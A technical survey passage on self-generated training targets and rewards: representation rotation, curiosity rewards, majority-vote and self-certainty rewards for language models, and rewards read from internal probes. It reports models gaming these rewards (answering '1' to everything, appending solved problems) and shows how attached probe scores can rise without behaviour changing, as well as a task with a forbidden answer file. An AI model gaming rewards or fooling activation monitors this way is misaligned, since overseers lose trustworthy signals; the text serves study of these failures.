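The finished DINOv3 has strong patch features, scoring 54.8 in segmentation in Mur-Labadia's comparison, against 47.9 for V-JEPA 2.1. But matching patch similarities within one image doesn't preserve all local information. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether a patch's colours and textures can be recovered from its representation, and whether the same spot has matching representations in two views. Anchoring to a checkpoint from DINO, an older method, clearly improved the matching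 between views in a ViT-B encoder but had mixed effects on the recovery of colours and textures. In the larger ViT-L, it improved that recovery in the deeper layers but didn't consistently improve the matching.

### Rotating the representation

A network can keep all its features and still move them to different places in its output. For example, suppose a representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, u and v, each with variance 1. If u is the concept of interest and a fixed reader uses the first coordinate as its score, the correlation between the score and the concept is 1.

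Now rotate every representation by 60 degrees. The new coordinates are

first: 0.5u − 0.866v

second: 0.866u + 0.5v

The variance of each is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Their covariance is 0.5 × 0.866 − 0.866 × 0.5 = 0. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are therefore unchanged. SIGReg's expected value is also unchanged, because it draws its directions evenly from all possible ones.

Rotating the embeddings by 60 degrees doesn't change the prediction loss if the predictor rotates its input back, makes its original prediction and rotates the result forward. The prediction and the target have then both turned by 60 degrees, so the distance between them is the same.

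The reader, however, now receives 0.5u − 0.866v, whose correlation with the concept is only 0.5. In general, the correlation is the cosine of the angle:

| Rotation | Correlation of the fixed reader with the concept |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0 |
| 180° | −1 |

The rotation loses no information, since a new linear reader that adds 0.5 times the first coordinate to 0.866 times the second recovers u exactly. Linear evaluation, which fits a new classifier each time, would give the same accuracy before and after the rotation. Effective rank and the Gram matrix wouldn't change either, because a rotation preserves the angle between any two representations.

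*Social-JEPA* (2026) describes a wider version of this freedom. If the prediction error is zero, it stays zero after any invertible linear change of the representation, as long as the predictor adapts to the change. Such a change can stretch the coordinates as well as rotate them. A spread term that requires uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance rules out stretching but still allows rotations and reflections.

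A moving-average target doesn't determine the orientation of the representation, because the predictor can map between the online network's coordinates and the target's. Even a frozen target doesn't determine it if the predictor is flexible. Ordinary weight decay doesn't help either, since rotating a layer's output leaves the sum of its squared weights unchanged.

The example shows only that these losses don't oppose a rotation. A loss that is completely flat in some direction doesn't push the network that way either. Noise from small batches could still make the network drift, and a second loss that rewards the reader's score could push it steadily in one direction.

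### When the true factors are recoverable

The rotation example assumes that the representation contains u and v. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove when it does. They suppose that a few independent factors, such as an object's position and the lighting, produce each image through an unknown nonlinear process. Each factor has correlation r between two views of the same scene.

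The main theorem assumes that the factors are Gaussian and that the representation has exactly as many channels as there are factors. Under these assumptions, if training reaches the lowest possible prediction loss and satisfies the Gaussian spread term, the representation equals the true factors up to a rotation or reflection. The proofs were checked by computer, with some standard background results taken as given.

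The argument depends on how well different functions of a factor agree between views. If a factor z has variance 1 and correlation r between views, its square, after centring and rescaling, has correlation r², and higher powers have lower correlations. For r = 0.9, the average squared difference between views is 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 for a channel that encodes z and 2(1 − 0.81) = 0.38 for one that encodes the square. Any nonlinear distortion therefore raises the loss, but a rotation leaves it unchanged.

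The guarantee weakens gradually if training falls short. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, let ε measure how far the outputs' covariance matrix is from the identity, and let D = δ/(2r(1 − r)). After the best rotation, the average squared distance from the true factors is at most

D + (ε + D)²

For r = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12.

They also prove that, among worlds with independent factors and additive noise whose statistics don't change between views, this guarantee holds only when the factors are Gaussian. For other distributions, the best representation may bend or compress a factor.

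The theorem also assumes that every factor has the same r. If instead one factor changes slowly, with r = 0.99, and another has r = 0.9, encoding each in its own channel gives a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22. Using the second channel for the square of the slow factor lowers the loss to 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, but the representation loses the fast factor completely, which is another form of the slow-feature problem. VICReg's penalties wouldn't prevent this, because the two channels are uncorrelated and have variance 1. SIGReg would penalise it, because the outputs lie on a parabola, but its weight would have to be high enough to outweigh the lower prediction loss.

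In simulations that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 1,024 factors almost perfectly with either SIGReg or VICReg. They then trained an encoder on images of a robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, the true angles explained 95 percent of the variance in the representation at r = 0.99. When the images came from recordings of the arm carrying out a task, the angles never explained more than about 50 percent. In those recordings, the angles weren't Gaussian and the two joints moved at different speeds.

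The number of channels also matters. If there are too few, the theory doesn't determine which factors the network keeps, and if there are too many, the extra channels have to collapse or repeat information. This may be why LeWorldModel did poorly on the two rooms, where it had to spread a very simple scene over 192 Gaussian channels. Maes and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

A remaining rotation is harmless for some uses. LeWorldModel's planner measures the distance to the goal, which a rotation doesn't change. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with such a distance gives the same actions in the rotated coordinates as in the true ones. But a rotation can break a readout that was fitted once and then frozen.

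### Checking features one at a time

The direct way to check which features survive is to train a separate probe for each property that matters. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear network to predict the block's angle from each model's representations. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true angles.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
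|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.979 | 0.995 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| PLDM | 0.745 | 0.972 |

The nonlinear probe recovers nearly all of the information about the angle from PLDM's representation, but the linear probe misses much of it. PLDM therefore keeps the angle in a form that a linear probe can't decode well.

An average over tasks can hide lower scores on some of them. *JEPA-DNA* (2026) continued the training of existing DNA models with a moving-average target and VICReg-style penalties. Each score is the probability that a linear classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For DNABERT-2, the score for finding where regulatory proteins bind rose from 0.788 to 0.839, but the score for recognising harmful mutations in genes fell from 0.624 to 0.610. Continuing the original training for the same amount of computing time lowered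 the mutation score further, to 0.605, so the new training objective may not have caused the drop.

A researcher can check whether a feature has moved by testing two probes on the same checkpoint with a fixed set of inputs, one probe fitted on an earlier checkpoint and the other newly fitted. If only the new probe works, the feature is still present but the old probe no longer reads it correctly. A rotation or reflection explains the whole change if and only if the Gram matrices of the network's outputs for those inputs, without rescaling, are identical at the two checkpoints. If both linear probes fail, a nonlinear probe can help distinguish a feature the network has lost from one it now encodes differently.

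## What happened when agents and language models were rewarded by their own outputs

The methods described so far used a network's outputs as targets for a prediction loss. Those outputs can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Researchers have tried this with agents that explore games and with language models that solve problems without an answer key.

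### Curiosity in game-playing agents

In some games, an agent that acts at random almost never scores, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Curiosity methods add a reward that the agent computes itself. An encoder turns each screen into a representation, usually called features. The agent predicts the next screen's features from the current ones and its own action, and its reward is the prediction error. Familiar situations are easy to predict, so the agent earns more in unfamiliar ones.

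If gradient descent trains the encoder to reduce the prediction error, the encoder can learn to output the same features for every screen, and the reward disappears. In the one-number example, an agent rewarded with the loss would lose more than 99 percent of its reward by t = 5 without having explored anything.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues avoided this collapse in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) by training the encoder on another task. A second network receives the features of two consecutive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. If the features are constant and four actions are equally likely, this network can only guess, and its loss is log 4, or about 1.39. A constant output is therefore now a poor solution.

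*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that the encoder in this design learns only from the action task, while the prediction error trains only the network that makes the prediction. The paper's own model trains the encoder on both losses and relies on the action task to prevent collapse. With either design, the features can leave out things that the agent's actions don't affect, as Sobal and colleagues found in their dot videos.

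Features that keep changing cause another problem, because the reward for the same screen changes with them. Yuri Burda and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of features in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018):

| Features | Do they contain what matters? | Do they stay the same during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes, but there are many to predict | Yes |
| Outputs of a random, frozen encoder | Not always | Yes |
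| Outputs of an encoder trained on the action task | They can miss what actions don't affect | No |

A frozen encoder can't collapse, for the same reason that BYOL's fixed random target couldn't.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also uses a frozen random network but does not predict the future. The random network turns the current screen into features, and a predictor is trained to reproduce those features on screens the agent has visited. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. The paper tests whether this error measures unfamiliarity using images of handwritten digits. A predictor trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit had lower error on new images of that digit when the mixture contained more of them.

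One objection is that a powerful enough training algorithm could make the predictor match the random network on every screen, and then nothing would count as new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes a milder version of this problem, in which the reward fades as the predictor adapts. The reward can therefore vanish without any collapse, since the target features still vary from screen to screen. The paper also warns that the method depends on a good initialisation of the random network.

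A random target also never gets better at describing the game. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) instead follows BYOL and takes its target features from a moving average of the agent's own encoder. The error in predicting them is both the training loss and the reward. The features can therefore improve during training, but they lack a frozen target's guarantee against collapse.

### Language models that agree with themselves

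In curiosity methods, collapse eliminates the reward, but a language model rewarded for producing outputs that agree with each other can get the maximum reward by collapsing.

Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally requires the correct answers. A self-agreement reward replaces them with a vote:

1. Sample several solutions to a problem from the model.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the label.
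3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model so that the rewarded solutions become more likely.

The solutions to one problem play the same role here as the views of one photograph. A model that answers "1" to every question gets a reward of 1 every time, just like a model that always answers correctly.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 solutions to each of 16 problems per step. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on three held-out sets of competition problems as it was before training. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or older AIME contests, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

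On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy instead peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered "1" to every problem and surrounded the answer with meaningless text. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

This matches the constant solution, but the collapse may affect only the final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 steps of voting on science problems. In its reasoning, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a problem about a sugar solution and τ₀/k for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both and received the full reward. Its internal activations must still have distinguished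 the two problems, so a check of their effective rank could have missed this failure.

### Why these rewards help first and then fail

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace both the gains and the failure to sharpening, their term for training that makes the model's most common answer even more common. Let p be that answer's probability, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). For β = 1, a probability of 0.4 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Actual training steps move only part of the way towards this optimum, but He and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

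The proof holds whether the answer is right or wrong. Training therefore helps on problems where the most common answer is correct but the model often misses it. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 problems, using a confidence reward instead of a vote. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the initial preference.

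Sharpening explains why the model settles on one answer to each problem, but not why different problems end up with the same answer. The number of training problems seems to affect whether this happens. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found that training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Wrong votes alone didn't cause the collapse. When they selected 32 problems on which almost every initial vote was wrong, the model still improved on held-out contests. Shafayat and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high when they trained on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, although the model came to give the same answer each time it attempted nearly any given problem. A good solver would also show this agreement within each problem, which differs from the constant solution, where every problem gets the same answer.

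Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of the number of problems with a small model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem with a strength set by λ. Each uᵢ receives 1/N of the training, and v receives a push from every problem. If different problems favour different answers, these pushes cancel and v stays at zero. But while the model is unsure, any small imbalance grows. With three sampled answers per vote, this happens as long as the probabilities are between 0.21 and 0.79.

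With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. The model collapses when N is above roughly

2.6/(λ²G)

where G is larger if the model starts out less certain, and 2.6 comes from fitting simulations. For λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for each problem's preferred answer, G is 0.51 and the limit is about 500 problems. In simulations with these settings, the transition came at about 536. Above it, accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent while the reward rose to 0.999.

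Ding then trained a small transformer to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. One version cancelled any push that was the same for all inputs, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared bias to its output brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the failure, although Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. The theory underestimates the risk in real networks. For one transformer, G was zero to three decimal places at the start, which should have made it safe according to the theory, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

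Ding also tried a spread term for answers, a bonus for using both answers equally often across problems. It stopped the transformer from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave confident, evenly divided answers that followed a rule unrelated to the task. Sobal and colleagues found the same weakness in spread terms for representations, which a fixed background could satisfy.

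### Language models that earn rewards for confidence

A confidence reward is computed from the probabilities the model assigns as it writes, so it doesn't require a vote. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups confidence rewards with voting as ways to replace an external reward with feedback from the model itself.

The best-known example is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Its reward is self-certainty. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability pⱼ to each of the V tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. Self-certainty is the average over all positions of

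−(1/V) Σⱼ log(V pⱼ)

Self-certainty is zero if all tokens are equally likely, and it grows as the model gives more of them very low probabilities. With four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08, while 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 give 3.80, even though the model would output the first token nearly every time in both cases. Self-certainty can therefore rise a lot while the text barely changes.

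Even so, the reward worked well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems and tested it on two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH500) and two sets of programming tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Match with the correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
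| Match with the majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results on maths and clearly better results on programming, even though all the training problems were mathematical. Some of the gains from this kind of training probably come from learning to follow instructions and format answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2 percent of GSM8K problems, partly because it often wrote repetitive nonsense, and Intuitor raised this to 71.1 percent.

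Other confidence rewards failed sooner, and most of their failures weren't constant outputs:

| Reward | What happened | Constant output? |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy of the next-token probabilities | Qwen2.5-1.5B produced the same character for every prompt | Yes |
| Probability of the whole solution | Solutions became very short | No |
| Average log-probability per token | Solutions became long and repetitive | No |

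The second failure occurs because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short solutions, but repeated text is easy to predict, so each repetition raises the average.

He et al. compared five self-computed rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of solutions per problem for each. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly, but nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the DAPO dataset. How soon training failed also depended heavily on the starting model. With majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps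 and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already been trained on worked solutions stayed accurate throughout the run.

### Live and frozen scorers

A frozen copy of the model might seem a safer source of rewards than the model being trained, but the evidence conflicts.

In Intuitor, the model being trained scores its own answers by computing its self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues compared this with scoring by a frozen copy of the original model. Around step 100, the model trained with the frozen scorer began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised the score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the model scored itself.

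Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite with majority voting. On DAPO, training collapsed when the votes came from the model being trained. When they instead collected the votes once from the original model and stored them, training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to what the first method reached before it collapsed.

One experiment froze the votes, and the other froze the scorer. A stored vote is a single answer to each problem that the model's later outputs can't change, so the model can earn the reward only by giving that answer. A frozen scorer still evaluates new text, so training can find text that it rates too highly, such as a wrong answer with an easy solved problem added at the end. This exploit differs from the constant solution because the scorer never changes and the model can still give different answers to different questions.

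These results favour stored labels over a frozen scorer, at least for these two rewards. They are weaker evidence that a live scorer is safe. Self-certainty also deteriorated in the longer experiments of He and colleagues, where the scorer was live. When Zhao and colleagues moved to Qwen2.5-7B, their original settings failed despite the live scorer. The model solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this more common. This behaviour closely resembles how the model exploited the frozen scorer. Zhao and colleagues stabilised training with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 solutions per problem.

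The way the score is used in training also matters. Intuitor uses self-certainty only to select which sampled solutions to make more likely. Zhao and colleagues also used it directly as a loss, so that gradient descent adjusted the weights to raise the score itself. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

A live scorer can recover from exploitation if it checks something specific. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After writing a solution, the model received a second prompt asking whether it was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as training exploited them, but their accuracy then recovered and the share of correct solutions kept rising. It probably helped that checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. The method was also sensitive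 to the wording of the checking prompt, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of the two they tried.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers for 1 percent of the DAPO problems were enough to identify the best stopping point. They also trained on only the third of the problems with the strongest initial agreement, and saw no collapse in three passes. The reward was close to its maximum almost from the start, so the model could gain little by exploiting it.

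Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, borrow more directly from self-supervised learning. In one version of their method, a moving average of the model supplies the votes, as in BYOL. In another, the model answers two wordings of the same problem, and the vote on each wording provides the label for the other. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, the results were as follows, in percent:

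| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's vote | 89.8 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Vote on another wording | 93.7 | 81.2 | 15.1 |
| Moving-average model's vote | 92.4 | 80.8 | 14.5 |

They report stable training with both versions. However, a model that answers "1" to every question, however worded, still gets the full reward once the moving average has caught up with it. In the one-number example, a moving average without a predictor only delayed the collapse, and this method has no equivalent of a predictor. Stable runs of limited length can't show that the method does more than delay collapse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes a similar point about safeguards such as TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. Such safeguards make wrong votes less likely to become entrenched,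 but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

A bonus for rare answers changes the reward itself. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large the bonus must be. Suppose 15 of 16 solutions agree, and each solution gets a bonus of −c log(share), where share is the fraction of the group with the same answer. The 15 each earn 1 + c log(16/15), and the remaining one earns c log 16. The rare answer earns more if c log 15 is above 1, so c must be above 0.37. For a group of G solutions with one differing answer, c must be above 1/log(G − 1).

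Many training methods also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group. A bonus added after this division has to be about two to three times larger. As with VICReg's variance penalty, the weight has to be sufficiently large, not just positive, and the size required depends on easily overlooked details such as when the bonus is added.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH-500 problems. Adding it before the division prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 solutions was correct, but a single solution was correct less often than with voting alone. They prove that a method that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most probable, so it can't correct a wrong majority, though it can keep a correct answer among the samples.

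*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) moves the scoring to a separate model. The reward is the average log-probability that this second model assigns to the tokens of the response. The model being trained can no longer get a reward just by agreeing with itself, and it can't change the scorer. But the scorer stays fixed while it rates new responses, so training could still find some that it rates too highly, as happened with Intuitor's frozen copy.

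## Rewarding an internal concept: which copy of the network reads it, and where the gradient flows

The rewards in the previous section came from a model's answers or from the probabilities it assigned to them. A self-read reward can also come from further inside, from the activations at one of the network's layers. The simplest reader is a linear probe. If z is the list of activations for one token, its score is

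v · z + c

Before training, a researcher chooses the direction v and the constant c using examples with and without the concept, such as honest and dishonest answers. During training, the model writes an answer and the reader scores the activations for each token. The reward is a summary of these scores, such as their average or maximum.

The activations depend on the model's weights as well as on the text, so the same answer can get different scores at different points in training. The researcher must therefore decide which copy of the model to run on the text, and whether to let gradients flow through the score into that copy's weights.

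### Four ways to read the concept

| Reader's source | What happens | Closest counterpart among self-generated targets |
|---|---|---|
| Live, attached | The reader scores the activations of the model being trained, and gradients flow through the score | Online network with gradients through both outputs |
| Live, detached | The reader scores the same activations, but training treats the score as a constant | Online network behind a stop-gradient, as in SimSiam |
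| Delayed copy | The reader scores the activations of a moving average of the model | Moving-average target, as in BYOL |
| Frozen copy | The reader scores the activations of a copy saved before training | Fixed random network |

Only the live model generates text. The delayed and frozen copies process that text, and the reader scores the resulting activations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) uses a live, attached score to make language models less harmful or more honest. A positive score means that the probe detects the unwanted property, and the loss for each token is max(0, 1 + score). This loss is zero once the score reaches −1, so lowering the score further does not reduce the loss. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

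*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to reduce the model's false claims. One pair of probes finds factual claims in an answer and flags those that are probably false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and two more probes score the retractions and corrections. During training, these two probes read the frozen copy's activations, so the model being trained can't change the score of a given piece of text. With the full system running, the model made 58 percent fewer false claims. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims by itself, 35 from placing the corrections inside the answer, and 13 from the corrections resolving false claims. Much of the gain therefore depends on running the probes alongside the trained model.

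Delayed copies are less common in rewards. In *RLP* (2025), a language model writes a short thought before it predicts the next token of a text. The reward compares the probability the live model assigns to the correct token after the thought with the probability a delayed copy, with a decay rate of 0.999, assigns to it without the thought. If these are 0.4 and 0.2, the reward is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. According to the paper, a frozen copy would fall too far behind for a useful comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the log ratio towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

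The closest experimental comparison is between copies of the network that supply a training target rather than a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a language model to match the outputs of a copy of itself that also sees worked demonstrations. A frozen copy gave stable training but weaker results, the live copy made training diverge, and a moving average of the model's weights did best. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also uses a moving average, in reinforcement learning, but as the reference model that a penalty keeps the trained model close to, rather than to read a concept.

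### Predicting a number and maximising one

Gradients flow through the same places in the counterparts in the table, but training teaches the network to predict a target and to increase a reward. A value of 3 is therefore always better than a value of 2 if it is a reward, but no better if it is a target.

In the one-number example, a weight trained against a fixed target settled at 0.8. A frozen reader usually provides no such resting point, because training keeps favouring text with a higher score, including text that the reader rates too highly, as happened with Intuitor's frozen scorer. BYOL's fixed random network was a poor source of targets because it had learned nothing about photographs, but a frozen reader uses a model that has already been trained, so its scores can be informative from the start.

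When a prediction and its target can both change, they can collapse to the same constant. A model with an attached reward can fail differently, by adding the same amount along the direction v to every activation. This raises every score without changing the activations' variances, covariances, or effective rank after subtracting the mean. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties therefore wouldn't change either. SIGReg would penalise the shift, because its target distribution has a mean of zero.

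### The two parts of the gradient

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, set out what an attached score adds. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and let S(y) be the score of that answer. The average reward is the sum of p(y)S(y) over all possible answers. With a live reader, both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule gives

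gradient of the average reward = Σ S(y) × (gradient of p(y)) + Σ p(y) × (gradient of S(y))

The sum with the gradient of p(y), which we can call the output part, makes the model more likely to write high-scoring answers. The sum with the gradient of S(y), the score part, changes the score the same answer gets. Detaching the score removes the score part. A frozen or delayed copy has no score part either, because its activations don't depend on the live weights during a training step.

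Nobody can add up all possible answers, so reinforcement learning estimates the output part from samples. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y). The output part is therefore the average, over sampled answers, of

S(y) × (gradient of log p(y))

Reinforcement learning needs the value of the score but not its derivative, so the score can also come from a person or a separate program. Fel and colleagues write the same split for a cost that training should reduce, and allow later tokens to have less weight.

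The score part can still improve behaviour. The layers that produce the activations also help produce the text, so a change in one often changes the other. The method of Libon and colleagues relies on this. But the score part can also increase the reward without changing the text.

### Adding 5 to every score

Suppose a model gives answer A or answer B, each with probability one half. The reader gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so the average reward is 0.5. If the activations shift so that both scores rise by 5, the average reward rises to 5.5, but the model still gives each answer half the time.

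To see how training treats this shift, let p be the probability of A and b the amount added to both scores. The average reward is

p(1 + b) + (1 − p)b = p + b

With an attached score, the gradient for b is always 1. If training controls p through its log-odds, the gradient for the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9. The push to shift the scores is therefore four times as strong as the push towards better answers when p is 0.5, and about eleven times as strong when p is 0.9. Starting from p = 0.5, better answers can add at most 0.5 to the reward, while shifting the scores can add any amount.

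A detached score provides no gradient for b. Many reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, also compare each answer's reward with the average of a group of answers to the same question. With one A and one B in the group, the comparison is the same before and after the shift:

| | Scores of A and B | Group average | Scores minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
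| After the shift | 6 and 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 |

The model learns to prefer A at the same rate in both cases, and gains nothing from the shift.

Subtracting the average mainly reduces noise. Without the subtraction, a sampled A contributes 0.5 to the gradient for the log-odds before the shift, and a sampled B contributes 0. After the shift, they contribute 3 and −2.5. The expected update is 0.25 in both cases, but individual samples vary much more after the shift. If training treats the average as a constant, subtracting it doesn't fix an attached score, because the gradient for b is still 1.

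A penalty can limit the shift. If the loss includes 0.1b², the push and the penalty balance at b = 5, which is the shift in the example. Libon and colleagues use a loss that stops pushing once every token's score is at most −1. But a uniform shift in the activations can also bring every score down to −1, so this cutoff limits the size of the shift without ensuring that behaviour has changed.

Even with a detached score, the average reward from a live reader is a poor measure of progress, because it can rise when the reader's scores shift as well as when the answers improve. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the highest average might therefore pick one with a large shift in scores rather than better answers. Scoring the new answers with the original model as well separates the two causes. Suppose the average started at 0.5, and since then p has risen to 0.7 and both of the live reader's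 scores have shifted up by 5. The average is now 5.7 with the live reader and 0.7 with the original model, so better answers account for 0.2 of the 5.2 increase and the shift in scores accounts for the other 5.

### Why detaching doesn't freeze the reader

Detaching stops gradients from flowing through the score, but the output part still changes the weights. At the next step, the reader scores activations produced by those changed weights, so the same text can get a different score even if the direction v and the constant c haven't changed.

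Suppose that after some training, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, purely as a side effect of other changes. Relative to their average, the scores are now −0.1 and +0.1, so training starts to favour B. No gradient pushed the scores in this direction. The representation may still contain as much information about the concept as before, as in the earlier example of a rotated representation.

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bounds how much drift in the model's activations can change the score of a fixed text. A drift of size d can change the score by at most L × d, where L is the most the score can change per unit of drift. For a linear probe, L is the length of v, so if v has length 1, a drift of 0.5 can change the score by at most 0.5. With a frozen copy, the activations for a fixed text don't drift, so its score can't change. Chu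 also cites work in which drift can grow with the square root of the number of steps. In that case, 100 times as many steps would produce ten times as much drift.

In Chu's own method, a small network reads LLaMA-3-8B's representations of the prompt and answer and adds a bonus to an ordinary reward. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of this bonus was 0.002 when the representations came from a frozen copy and 0.087 when they came from the model being trained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, the frozen version won 90.8 percent of comparisons and the live version 87.1 percent. The same training algorithm without the bonus won 84.3 percent, so the bonus still helped despite the drift. The bound of zero also doesn't limit the score of new text, because it applies only to text that stays the same.

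Activations drift even when the reward is unrelated to an internal concept. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this drift in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during GRPO training on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers in the required format. They used a sparse autoencoder, which described each list of activations using 32 features from a dictionary of 12,288. They used the same dictionary for every checkpoint, so each feature corresponded to the same direction throughout training.

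The overlap between the original model's active features and the trained model's fell steadily from 1 to 0.716 over 600 steps. Overlap here is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either. Du and colleagues describe the change as about 28 percent turnover. If the two sets are the same size, about 83 percent of the original features were still active. The dictionary left about half of the activations' variance unexplained, so the measurement covers only part of the drift.

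The drift was largest near the model's output. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27 of 28, compared with 0.013 at layers 6 and 13. Many of the features that grew respond to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of equations. About 86 percent of the total growth happened in the first 50 steps. In a run like this, a reader near the output could start to drift early, while one in the middle would probably be more stable.

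Ordinary fine-tuning has a similar effect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning usually preserves the concepts that probes detect, but shifts their representations enough to make the old probes less accurate. New probes fitted on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Rewarding a model for not looking up the answer

Fel and colleagues compared attached, detached and frozen scores in a task with an obvious way to cheat. Qwen3.5-9B had to solve Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section, but the prompt gave only a range that contained the target number. The target itself was in a separate file, which the prompt told the model not to open. The model could also find the target without opening the file, because it was always the lowest number in the range. A solution after n attempts earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, whether or not the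 model had opened the file.

The researchers then added a penalty based on an internal score:

1. Sample 32 attempts at each puzzle.
2. For each attempt, project the activations at layer 19 onto a direction that represents the forbidden behaviour, and keep the highest value for any token.
3. Subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Multiply the result by up to 0.4 and subtract it from the reward.

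An attempt that scores 1.5 standard deviations above the group's average therefore loses up to 0.6. The multiplier shrinks when rewards within a group vary little and is zero when they are all equal.

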